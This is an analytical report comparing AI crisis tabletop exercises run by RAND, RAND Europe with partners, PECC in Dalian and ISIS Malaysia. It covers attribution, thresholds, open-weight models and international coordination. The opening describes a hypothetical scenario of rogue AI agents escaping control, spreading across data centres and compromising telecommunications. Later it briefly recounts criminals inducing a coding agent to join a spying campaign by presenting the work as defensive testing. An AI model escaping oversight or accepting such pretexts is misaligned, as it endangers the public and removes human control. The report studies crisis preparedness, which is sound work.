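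By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. All four groups wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area and would also destroy equipment needed for recovery. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

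Players in two runs also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. The players didn't reach agreement in either run, but in both they thought the government would need a communications plan in any case.

Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Every plan that involved companies or foreign governments relied on officials being able to reach them and know who they were speaking to. A list of foreign contacts is of little use if an AI can answer the calls, so governments would also need a secure channel.

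### One group of officials and three of mostly analysts

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, with small changes along the way to sharpen the discussion. The groups were very different.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
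| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. The other three runs had 33 analysts and six officials. The third group had one official and nine junior analysts.

Analysts may be the better judges of some questions, such as how an AI agent could copy itself between data centres, but their decisions in an exercise are weaker evidence of how a government would behave. An analyst playing the Treasury Secretary might agree to close the banks for a day, while someone who had worked at the Treasury might know who has the power to order it and how long the lawyers would need.

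Findings that came up in every run are therefore more reliable than the rest, because the group of officials must have reached them too. They include the search for a culprit, the fear of further attacks, the doubts about a large shutdown and the need to cooperate with China. Public messaging came up in two runs and compromised telecommunications in one, but Smith and colleagues do not say which runs these were. Even so, the only evidence from a group made up entirely of officials is one two-hour conversation.

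RAND mainly invited people from offices concerned with AI or national security, then found others through recommendations and by approaching policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This probably improved the discussions. But the exercises may exaggerate how readily a real committee would believe that an AI had gone rogue, since some of its members might never have considered the possibility.

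RAND ran the exercises on its own initiative and funded them from its income and philanthropic gifts. It can publish recommendations, but no department has to follow them.

### Nobody played Beijing

In the second turn, all four groups concluded that cooperation with China was vital, but every player sat on the American committee, so no one could refuse on China's behalf.

This limits what the exercise can show about governance interoperability. It is decent evidence that American officials and analysts would see the need for foreign help and want diplomatic plans ready beforehand, but not that the help would come. A Chinese official might doubt the American account, lack the authority to disconnect a data centre, or demand that the United States disconnect its own first. Allies could also hesitate. If an agent had infected a German data centre that ran hospital systems, the German government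 might want its own experts to confirm the danger before it cut the power.

RAND could test some of this by having a second group play China in another room. The two groups could exchange messages through the facilitators, and each would have to decide what to reveal. That would take about twice as many players and probably more than two hours. Having the facilitator read out a Chinese reply would take fewer people and less time, but RAND would then be deciding how China behaved.

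Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with better-developed options. For instance, players might be able to attribute the attack quickly or defend infrastructure that had received earlier investment. RAND may also give future groups draft playbooks to criticise. These changes would help show which preparations make a difference, but none adds a foreign government to the exercise.

Some of RAND's later games did involve people from other countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its European games covers 17 held in Europe or based on European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Such games can show what Europeans would want in a crisis, but RAND would need to have Europeans and Americans play opposite each other to find out whether they would accept each other's evidence.

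### Later games with the culprit still in doubt

RAND has since combined the results of 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 in a wider study of loss of control. The games did not include Robot Insurgency and, according to RAND, used five other scenarios. Two dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Players had to prepare for a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. In this study, losing control of an AI is only one part of that breakdown, so the preparations involve companies and civil society as well as security officials.

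Cyber Surprise is the closest of the five to Robot Insurgency. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which players again formed the Principals Committee. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies then begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon.

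In the scenario, the evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, an AI may have escaped its operators, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion. Unlike the Robot Insurgency players, these groups never learned for certain which explanation was correct.

Many of them still favoured escalation, proposing to sabotage the Chinese system or to use any remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. If the AI had in fact escaped, sabotage would have meant attacking the country whose engineers were best placed to stop it.

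The scenario's opening may explain some of this. Cyber Surprise begins with a Chinese breakthrough and an American loss, whereas Robot Insurgency begins with similar attacks all over the world. The players also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that officials who lack an attribution may act on whichever suspicion the first reports gave them, rather than wait for an attribution or stick to no-regret measures.

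### Why attribution might have to be joint

Players were slow to identify who was responsible even when the organisers had made it China. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare scenario covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the president's senior advisers.

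Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. In Robot Insurgency, the attack is obvious and only the attacker's identity is unknown. In Societal Warfare, players also had to distinguish genuine protest from foreign influence, and both from sabotage. They thought the false stories worked mainly because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies, and less because the stories were convincing. Proving that China had spread a story would not resolve the grievance behind it.

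Players called coordination with allies essential but underdeveloped. RAND concludes that the United States and its allies could respond more effectively if they attributed such campaigns and acted against them together, but lack the mechanisms to do so. It recommends joint attribution, dedicated institutions for a collective response, export controls, and more varied supply chains.

Suppose a forged video about a new data centre spreads in Ohio and Bavaria, and someone then sets fire to the data centre in Ohio. German investigators have the records of the accounts that posted the video. Police in Ohio have a suspect, and American intelligence has found a suspicious payment. None of them could make a strong case alone. Combining their evidence would make the case stronger, and if both governments announced the result, other countries would find it harder to dismiss as an American accusation.

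Joint attribution has drawbacks. The governments would need a common standard of proof and a safe way to share intelligence, and a government that feared losing trade with China might refuse to sign. It could also take longer than national attribution, which players already find too slow. Allies could reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence they would exchange and how certain they had to be before acting.

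The games also exposed gaps between federal and state authorities. State and local officials may be the first to face a campaign, without clear contact with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems under attack. This would also weaken coordination with allies, because the federal government cannot share local information it never receives.

Societal Warfare, like Robot Insurgency, had only American roles, so the finding about allies reflects what players thought the United States needed from its allies. An ally might see different gaps, such as American agencies that asked for evidence but shared little of their own.

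### Findings that recur across scenarios

In October 2025 Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Robot Insurgency's 50 players account for about 100 of those hours. The number of runs has since grown into the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", so the exercises are useful for finding needs that recur in quite different crises.

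The exercises most consistently pointed to the government's need to judge AI systems for itself. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to analyse the agents quickly. In Cyber Surprise, they lacked reliable information about both the Chinese system and comparable American ones. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, where the same need arose without any attack. In that scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players had no easy way to check either claim.

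A separate RAND *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption recommends that governments evaluate frontier AI systems independently instead of relying on what the laboratories report. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France also wanted the capacity to do this.

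A closely related need is for arrangements with AI companies before a crisis. Players wanted them in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, and RAND recommends them after the Societal Warfare games. This need appears in crises with and without an attacker, so it is less likely to come from the plot of one scenario. Attribution is also a recurring problem, but only in scenarios written to hide or blur the culprit's identity.

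The call for more playbooks appears almost everywhere, but it is weaker evidence because RAND asks every group which playbooks it needs. The number of games can also mislead, because some probably appear in both the loss-of-control study and RAND's study of economic disruption. Each study covers 26 games and includes the Business and Civil Society scenario, and their dates overlap. RAND staff designed the games and often played in them. For the economic study, an internal AI tool combined the notes before people reviewed the result. A similar finding from another organisation, with its own scenario and players, would add more evidence than another RAND game.

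The tension between competing and cooperating with China also recurs, and better attribution would only partly resolve it. Two Moonshots had no attacker to identify, yet players still disagreed about China. Those most afraid of falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. A committee could split in the same way over how much to tell China, even if it knew for certain that a rogue agent had caused the deaths in Los Angeles.

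## The same AI cyber crisis played in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted help from other governments, but all of them were playing Americans. RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run separate tabletop exercises in the same "Day After" format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each exercise had 15 to 20 players, who took the roles of cabinet members.

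Shamir and colleagues published the results in July 2026. The results are better evidence of how officials think than most of the Robot Insurgency runs, which had few officials. The crisis, which the organisers based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is also more ordinary. It involves criminals misusing an AI model, with no escaped agents.

### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

FlowGPT is a fictional frontier model from a developer that the state has publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a similar real case, a spying campaign whose operators built their own software around a commercial coding agent and got the model to take part by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic, the American company that developed the model, reported in November 2025 that it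 had disrupted the campaign.

Anthropic could do this because it ran the model itself. If FlowGPT also runs on its developer's servers, the cabinet can ask the company to close the criminals' accounts, look up their requests and add safeguards for every user at once. If the company refuses, the government can threaten its funding.

The second turn introduces a competitor's open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards, so almost everything the cabinet could have asked of FlowGPT's developer is now useless.

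| What the cabinet might want | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the criminals | The developer closes their accounts | Criminals run their own copies, without accounts |
| Find out what they are doing | The developer searches its usage records | Nobody has central records |
| Add safeguards | The developer changes the model for everyone | Criminals keep the old version or remove the safeguards |
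| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |

The new developer might be willing to help but unable to. A government could ask download sites to remove the model and cloud companies to refuse to run it, which would slow down criminals who don't have powerful computers. But the government would have to persuade many companies instead of one, and some of them will be abroad.

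The rival also makes it less useful to restrict FlowGPT, because criminals can switch to the new model in an afternoon, while a company that has built its customer service on FlowGPT may need months. A cabinet that shut FlowGPT down in the first turn would have gained time, but it would have hurt its own developer and perhaps sent customers to the competitor.

How much time a government has to prepare depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about five to 22 months, depending on the task. By August 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the gap on cyber tasks was real but narrowing. The exercise's timing is therefore harsh, but its premise that open-weight models will catch up is reasonable. A government that sees criminals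 misuse a closed model should assume that it has some months, at most, to prepare for the same attacks from an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

### When do many small attacks become a national crisis?

The officials first had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or a surge in ordinary crime that the police could handle. With no agreed thresholds for escalation, they spent time debating this instead of responding. They concluded that governments need to set these thresholds before a crisis.

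AI-enabled crime makes the decision hard because it can grow without a single dramatic event. In three weeks, criminals might lock the files of 60 dental practices, nine town halls and a regional bus company. Each victim reports to a different police station, and no case alone would make a cabinet meet. Someone has to add up the cases and notice that they share a cause.

A government could set its threshold by the use of AI or by the damage. A threshold based on the use of AI fails in the second turn, because there are no central usage records to prove which model the criminals used. A white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that for most purposes governments can now assume that attackers use AI, and should ask how much it adds to their abilities and what effects it has. That favours a threshold based on damage, such as the number of hospitals that have had to turn patients away,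 but such a threshold takes effect only after people have suffered. An earlier trigger, such as a test showing that a model can break into a common type of hospital system, could alert officials without yet calling the cabinet.

Thresholds also matter between countries. If the Netherlands declares a crisis after attacks on three hospitals and Germany after attacks on ten, Dutch ministers could ask for urgent help from German officials who still consider the attacks routine. Setting national thresholds separately would help each government act faster but would not solve this problem, which is one reason for proposals to set international thresholds.

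### Acting against a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government supports because it wants a strong domestic firm in an important industry. In the exercise, the cabinet had to judge one such company, FlowGPT's developer, after promising voters that it would succeed. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of harming a strategic asset.

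Officials may have found this decision easier than ministers would. A civil servant playing the economy minister does not have to explain it to a party or an electorate, and has no public ties to the company's founder. If even officials found the national champion a dominant issue, a real cabinet would probably hesitate longer.

State support also gives a government influence. The players pointed out that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers, and they wanted structured channels for it. A government should demand this information before it pays. A grant agreement could oblige the developer to report large-scale misuse within a day and to let government testers examine each new version. During a crisis, a threat to withdraw the money is less believable, because the state would be destroying its own investment. *Infinite Potential—Insights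 on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies. A government could use one to decide in advance which body may restrict a champion's model, and this should probably not be the ministry that chose to fund the company.

In the scenario, the players act as the national champion's home government. Governments are most likely to clash when the attacks are carried out with a neighbouring country's model. If FlowGPT were French, for example, ministers in Berlin and The Hague would have no grant to withdraw and little patience with French concerns about the company's share price.

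A European cabinet may have no domestic champion to act against. *Is Europe prepared for AGI?* (RAND, 2026) puts European models six to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so criminals would have good reason to prefer an American or Chinese model. Europe has limited influence over those models, and other governments may use their own influence first. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic block users outside the United States from its Fable model. If the developer is foreign, a European cabinet could start the first turn with little more leverage than FlowGPT's backers had in the second turn.

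### Relying on the developer's word

The cabinets had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer's voluntary risk assessment may have been biased, because a company facing a shutdown has an interest in reporting that criminals could have done the same damage without its model.

That claim might be true, and the right response depends on whether it is. If FlowGPT lets a beginner carry out attacks that used to take a skilled team, restricting it could prevent many of them. If it only saves experienced criminals some time, a shutdown would deprive the country of a useful product and barely reduce the number of attacks. An independent test could compare how far the same people get with and without the model. Few governments could organise one within days unless they already had the staff, the computers and access to the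 model.

The officials wanted this technical capacity in place before a crisis. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, has an interest in that result because it exists to evaluate AI, but American players in RAND's other games asked for the same thing. The EU has less of this capacity than Britain. RAND puts the funding of the EU's AI Office at €46 million and that of the British institute at £100 million, more than twice as much, although money is only a rough measure of what either could do in a crisis.

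The second turn improves the government's position on this point. It can download the open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission. Every other government can do the same, and they can compare their results on the same model, as the institutes did with Llama. This makes it much easier for ministers to agree on how dangerous the model is, although they lose control over it.

### Which systems to protect, and whom to warn

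The officials' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on important systems. These ideas can conflict, because a general restriction would also apply to defenders, such as a hospital security team that might want to use the model to search its own network for weaknesses. Allowing only vetted organisations to use it would avoid this, but someone would need to have a list of them.

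National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide where to send help first. If 200 organisations call an agency that has 30 specialists, the agency must already know which water company has pumps that anyone can reach over the internet. The players asked for systematic reviews of cyber defences. This is the most robust of their proposals because the reviews would help against FlowGPT, its rival and criminals without AI.

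Officials found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful public communication than broad warnings or silence. A hospital, for example, can act more easily on "install this update tonight" than on "beware of AI attacks". They also discussed using the crisis to obtain money and political support for lasting preparations. That may be how governments work, but money that arrives after the second turn comes too late for the months in which only the closed model was dangerous.

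They also had to decide which other governments to inform. The options included keeping threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies and sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries. Suppose French investigators discover that the criminals are exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. A small group can exchange details quickly and protect the source. Wide sharing lets far more hospitals fix the flaw, but tells hostile states about it before everyone has installed the update.

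The case for sharing widely is stronger once the open-weight model is out, because no government can contain it alone and the criminals' servers could be anywhere. *Beyond the Binary* calls for cross-border intelligence sharing and joint drills on the misuse of such models. The Paris Peace Forum's white paper adds a practical reason to share, since each group involved sees only part of an attack. A developer may have the criminals' instructions to the model, a hospital the damaged files and a bank the ransom payment. With the open-weight rival, the developer's part is missing, which makes the others more valuable.

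### What a comparison of the three countries would need

Three countries played the same scenario, but Shamir and colleagues combine the sessions in their summary and give no results by country. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary whether the French officials protected the champion for longer than the Dutch, or whether the Germans set a higher threshold for a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues also refer to six dominant issues but list seven.

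Separate results for each country would still be hard to interpret, because each held only one session and a single forceful player can change a group's decision. If the German group had acted against FlowGPT and the French group had not, the difference could have come from national policy or from the person playing the finance minister.

A real comparison would need several groups in each country, with officials of similar rank from equivalent ministries. At fixed points, each player should write down a decision before discussion starts, such as whether to declare a crisis or whether to restrict the model. Analysts could then check whether groups from different countries differed more than groups from the same one. They would also have to separate legal limits from preferences, since a Dutch minister who does not order a shutdown may oppose it or may lack the power to order it. A better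 plan would solve only the lack of power.

The background should also be the same in each country. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI developers, so French players may have had a real company in mind when they discussed FlowGPT. An organiser could test for this by giving some groups a scenario with a leading domestic AI company and others the same scenario with a foreign one.

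Even that design would only compare governments, not show whether they can work together. Each government played alone, so officials discussed cooperation but did not practise it, as in Robot Insurgency. They wanted multilateral frameworks that could start quickly, because international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but the exercise did not measure how long France and Germany would take to agree.

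Running the exercise with all three cabinets at the same time, and with FlowGPT's developer in only one of the countries, would test this directly. The German players could ask the French to restrict the model, and the French could refuse, delay or ask for proof. Large joint exercises are feasible in Europe. About 5,000 experts took part in a two-day EU cyber exercise in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test* (2026).

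### Brussels or the national capitals?

All three countries belong to the EU, so their cabinets would share the response with EU institutions. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a German minister who wanted to use the Act against FlowGPT would now have to go through the Commission. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer if it refuses. These powers took effect only in August 2026, a month after RAND published the exercises.

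Most of the other tools remain national. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe, notes that member states keep control of defence, intelligence and infrastructure, and that EU decisions requiring consensus are slow in a crisis. The authority that could restrict the model may therefore lack the intelligence that justifies doing so, while the government that has that intelligence may be protecting a national champion. National governments take on a larger role in the second turn, because ordering the withdrawal of an open-weight model does little and the remaining work is mainly policing and defending networks.

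RAND's 17 European games cover a wider range of AI crises. RAND used them to identify the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought Europe would need. Its summary does not divide responsibility for these between the EU and its member states, and a playbook for Europe is of little use until it names who acts. The paper by the Centre for Future Generations addresses the same gap at EU level by recommending that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI, with the political weight of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

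The 17 games are also weaker evidence about Europeans than their number suggests. Some count as European because of their scenario, so they may have been played outside Europe by people who aren't European. Some may also have been included in RAND's study of loss of control. A game about the division of powers would need at least one player representing the AI Office and others representing national governments, each limited to the powers their institution really has.

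## Exercises on AI disruption in the Asia-Pacific

On 24 August 2026, about 40 people from a dozen economies met in the Chinese city of Dalian to work together on a single invented crisis, whereas the German, Dutch and French officials played the FlowGPT crisis in separate sessions. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of national committees from business, government and universities, ran the exercise alongside a meeting of senior officials from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). APEC is a forum of 21 members, including both China and the United States. It calls them economies because Taiwan and Hong Kong are among them.

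Luo and Miailhe (2026), from PECC's Chinese and French Pacific committees, wrote the main account of the exercise. They believe the exercise was the first of its kind at a meeting of APEC's senior officials.

### Three rounds in under two hours

The players came from governments, companies, universities and think tanks, and all acted as "regional experts". They had to make decisions during the crisis, brief APEC's senior officials and recommend how the region should prepare for the next one. One taskforce covered the North Pacific and the other the South Pacific. According to the PECC (2026) programme, the session lasted an hour and 55 minutes, which left less than 40 minutes for each of the three rounds, even before subtracting time for the closing discussion.

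In the scenario, AI-enabled systems disrupt shipping and trade across the region. PECC named no provider, avoided current regional issues and required no technical knowledge. It kept the materials secret until the session began. It also set the scenario slightly ahead of current practice, so that players would recognise what the AI could do but have no established arrangements for responding to it.

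In every round, each player rated their concern, the economic impact and how well they understood the cause. These ratings are a useful addition to the notetaking in RAND's exercises, because a quiet player's rating counts as much as a talkative one's. They also record how opinion changed during the crisis, which people tend to misremember once they know the outcome.

Luo and Miailhe report only the direction of the ratings, and the round-by-round figures do not appear to be public. The spread of ratings would matter because an average concern of four on a five-point scale could mean that everyone chose four, or that half chose three and half chose five. In the second case, half the participants might want to call ministers while the other half wanted to wait. Separate averages for the two taskforces would also show whether they saw the same events in the same way. Averages for each economy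 would mean little, since a dozen economies sent only three or four people each on average.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Concern and the estimated economic impact rose sharply from the second round, but players' understanding of the cause stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that arrangements which start only after someone has confirmed the cause will start too late.

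The players' understanding rose slowly partly because the organisers had scripted when to reveal the cause. Their reaction is more informative, because they judged the disruption serious without knowing what had caused it. The Americans in Robot Insurgency faced similar uncertainty, but most of their preferred responses depended on who had attacked.

An alert could instead depend on the effects. Four ports might agree to contact each other whenever waiting times double within a day. A typhoon would also trigger this alert, but a false alarm would lead only to a few phone calls. An alert that automatically stopped ships would need much better evidence.

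The second finding was that players had more trouble diagnosing the problem than getting information about it. There is no accepted way to recognise and categorise AI incidents, and Luo and Miailhe report that participants from every economy had this problem. In a real disruption, a port might record a software fault and the customs service a backlog, while the cybersecurity agency recorded nothing because nobody had broken in. None of the three would be wrong, but a foreign authority could not tell from their records that it should look for the same problem.

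The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, came to similar conclusions after a roundtable in Athens. It found that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent, that incidents were detected too late and that the capacity to respond existed in plans but not in practice. Its evidence also comes from discussion among people already interested in the subject. A common list of categories would help participants exchange information, but it would not settle the legal position, since one event can fall under several reporting rules.

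PECC's (2026) briefing to APEC's senior officials gave a slightly different account. It reported large differences in participants' ability to detect, assess and respond to an incident, and it recommended training. These differences are compatible with a shared lack of categories. Singapore and a small Pacific island state could both lack a name for the problem, yet Singapore might notice it days earlier. If the disruption began in the island state, how early other countries were warned would depend on how quickly officials there noticed it.

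Third, cooperation across borders was late and improvised because there was no agreed channel for it. The players were all in one conference centre with no other work that afternoon, so cooperating was easier for them than it would be for officials in a real crisis. Neither account gives the length of the delay, and a two-hour game could not measure it anyway. The better evidence is that about 40 people, some of them from governments, apparently could not name an existing channel that would have worked.

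### When every system works as intended

The damage in Dalian came from the way AI systems interacted, not from a malicious actor. Each system did what its operator wanted. Players called the disruption a market failure of coordination.

The published accounts do not describe the systems, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Two ports in neighbouring countries can each unload ten ships a day, and three shipping lines send them a total of 18 ships a day, so the ports have room to spare. Every morning, each line's AI system checks how many ships are waiting at each port and sends that day's arrivals to the one with the shorter queue. One morning, after fog, ten ships are waiting at the eastern port and none at the western one.

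| Day | Waiting in the morning | Where all 18 new ships go | Waiting in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East 10, west 0 | West | East 0, west 8 |
| 2 | East 0, west 8 | East | East 8, west 0 |
| 3 | East 8, west 0 | West | East 0, west 8 |

The queue moves from one port to the other every day and never clears, even though the two ports could together unload 20 ships a day. If someone had sent ten ships west and eight east each day, the queue would have cleared in five days.

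Importers also use AI to manage their stock. Because deliveries have become unreliable, these systems order extra goods as a precaution, which raises arrivals from 18 ships a day to 21. The queue now grows by at least one ship a day, however well the shipping lines choose their ports.

Neither an engineer at any of these companies nor a cybersecurity agency would find a fault or an intruder. A sandbox would probably have missed the problem too, because it usually tests one company's product at a time. The routing software would have rightly passed, since it would save time for a line whose competitors did not use it.

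The two taskforces worked separately, but both asked for an agreed channel from technical staff up to trade officials, a clear allocation of responsibility with a human in the loop, and cooperation on standards. In the invented case, the channel would let someone at the eastern port learn that the western port had the opposite problem on alternate days.

A human in the loop would help much less. A dispatcher at each shipping line would see that the software had picked the shorter of the two queues and approve the decision. The dispatcher would need to know what the other two lines were about to do, or someone would need the authority to limit how many ships all three could divert. Players also agreed that people may delegate authority to a system but remain responsible for what it does. That principle is sound, but here it would hold three dispatchers responsible even though each did their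 job properly.

On standards, the taskforces proposed a roadmap for using AI in trade that included arrangements for incidents. They cited the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, as a precedent. The IMO's main safety rules are treaties that bind the countries that join them. APEC, however, works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, as City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) notes. APEC could therefore recommend a limit on diversions, but each government would have to impose it.

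### What the neutral scenario left out

The scenario involved no real dispute or named company, which probably made it much easier to bring people from a dozen economies to a conference centre in China. Speakers from both the Chinese and the American PECC committees were on the day's programme. If the scenario had been about Chinese software in an American port, some of them might have stayed away or spent the afternoon defending their governments.

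The drawback was that nobody had to deal with blame. In the game the harm turned out to be an accident, but real officials watching ships pile up outside their largest port would have to consider sabotage, and they might withhold information from the country whose data they needed. Because the scenario had no named provider, no player had to ask a foreign company for its records or decide whether to believe its explanation.

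The exercise also provided little evidence about legal duties, because its participants were "regional experts" with no legal powers. A real port authority might not be allowed to share its customers' data with another country, and a transport ministry might have no power to order a shipping line to ignore its software. In the invented case, the obvious remedy is for the three lines to share their plans every morning, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

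At APEC's own summit that November, Taiwan's delegation disclosed the evening before the leaders' text appeared that members were still arguing over terms, including whether to write "AI" or "SI" (super intelligence, the name President Trump prefers), according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation cautioned against treating this as simply a clash between the United States and China, and pointed out that APEC often negotiates until the last minute. Still, if members find it this hard to agree on a name for the technology, they could take years to agree on a list of incident categories.

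Other organisers have focused on the politics. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), an American think tank, included an exercise on the geopolitics of frontier AI in a conference for 33 people from institutes in 18 countries. Researchers can argue about rivalry between countries without committing a government to anything. PECC had good reason to avoid the subject, because it wanted recommendations to give officials in the same week.

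### How much the organisers already believed

Some findings from the Dalian exercise were close to assumptions built into the scenario. The players found that response arrangements were missing, but PECC had deliberately chosen a scenario for which none existed. They identified the harm from interacting systems only because the organisers had written it into the story.

The organisers also had their own views. Miailhe (2026) had told PECC's general meeting in May that open, trade-dependent economies were the most exposed to AI-related threats. The facilitator, AI Safety Asia, is a non-profit that trains officials and brings them together with technical experts. In March, AI Safety Asia (2026) had argued that AI governance lacked working channels between the people who evaluate the technology. It had earlier requested $60,000 for a summit session on "AI crisis diplomacy" and follow-up calls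 with governments, which it hoped would lead to concrete proposals. These views do not make the findings wrong, but an exercise run by an organiser with no proposal to promote would be a useful check on them.

Chatham House, a British think tank, and AI Safety Asia planned a tabletop exercise in Geneva for July 2026. The Dalian format probably came from this exercise, since PECC says the format first ran that month alongside the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No results from Geneva appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare the two groups of players as a further check.

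In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026, Chatham House researchers argue that a crisis could produce lasting international rules if decision-makers are ready for it. They recommend drafting treaty frameworks beforehand, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. The Dalian players asked for a contact channel, which is more modest and probably quicker to arrange because it does not need a treaty.

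PECC's recommendations reached APEC's officials quickly, through the briefing and a written contribution to a policy dialogue the next day, but little of them appears in the leaders' text. According to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), on AI regulation the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion.

The risks the leaders named also differed from those in Dalian. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes a passage on data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse. APEC (2026) had listed much the same risks in a ministerial statement in July, before the exercise. These are reasonable priorities, since scams already cost people money every day. But a warning system designed to detect crime would probably miss an unintended failure, such as two ports' software repeatedly sending ships back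 and forth.

### Malaysia's four-week crisis

An earlier exercise in Malaysia tested whether the agencies of a single government would work together. On 22 September 2025, the think tank ISIS Malaysia and the US Embassy in Kuala Lumpur ran a tabletop exercise for Malaysian policymakers, security agencies, regulators and businesses. The scenario was a four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation at a politically sensitive time. It escalated in three phases, from false stories to attacks on physical systems to a national crisis. The players advised ministers and agencies on what to do.

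According to ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector*, players handled their own agencies' responsibilities well but mostly did not coordinate, even though the facilitators had told them at the start that they could. ISIS Malaysia offers two explanations. Players may have thought they had to stay in their assigned roles, or the agencies may have had no relationships or procedures to draw on. The exercise cannot show whether the fault was in the game or in the government.

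Players also concentrated on immediate problems. They opened investigations but were unsure what should follow, including whether the findings had to go through the Attorney General's Chambers before Malaysia could publicly blame anyone. They could escalate problems to the National Security Council, but ISIS Malaysia doubts that a central council is enough when the agencies below it have no shared systems or joint procedures. It recommends clearer thresholds for attacks that combine disinformation with damage to infrastructure, possibly using a traffic-light system.

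ISIS Malaysia also warns that such attacks can spread within hours, while coordination between agencies usually takes days or weeks. This is plausible for most governments, but the exercise offers only weak evidence, since it compressed four weeks into less than a day and could not have timed a real response. A drill that required one agency to get a signed decision from another would give a better estimate of the delay.

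The organisers acknowledged other limits in the design. The situation reports that opened each phase did not reflect what players had done, so players who started an investigation in the first phase heard nothing more about it in the second and gave up. Players became absorbed in the crisis only late in the second of the three phases. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman, who heads the armed forces' cyber division, had warned in his opening remarks against exercises that are too scripted. ISIS Malaysia recommends that the next exercise last a full day.

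The Malaysian result makes the request from Dalian look harder to meet, because an international channel can pass on only what the person at the other end knows. If the eastern port in the invented case were Malaysian, a foreign official might reach the right person at the cybersecurity agency within minutes. That person could report that there had been no intrusion, but might not know that eight ships were stuck outside the port or that the trade ministry had been taking complaints for a week. Malaysia's traffic lights might not help either, because they are meant to detect hostile campaigns and this disruption is not an attack.

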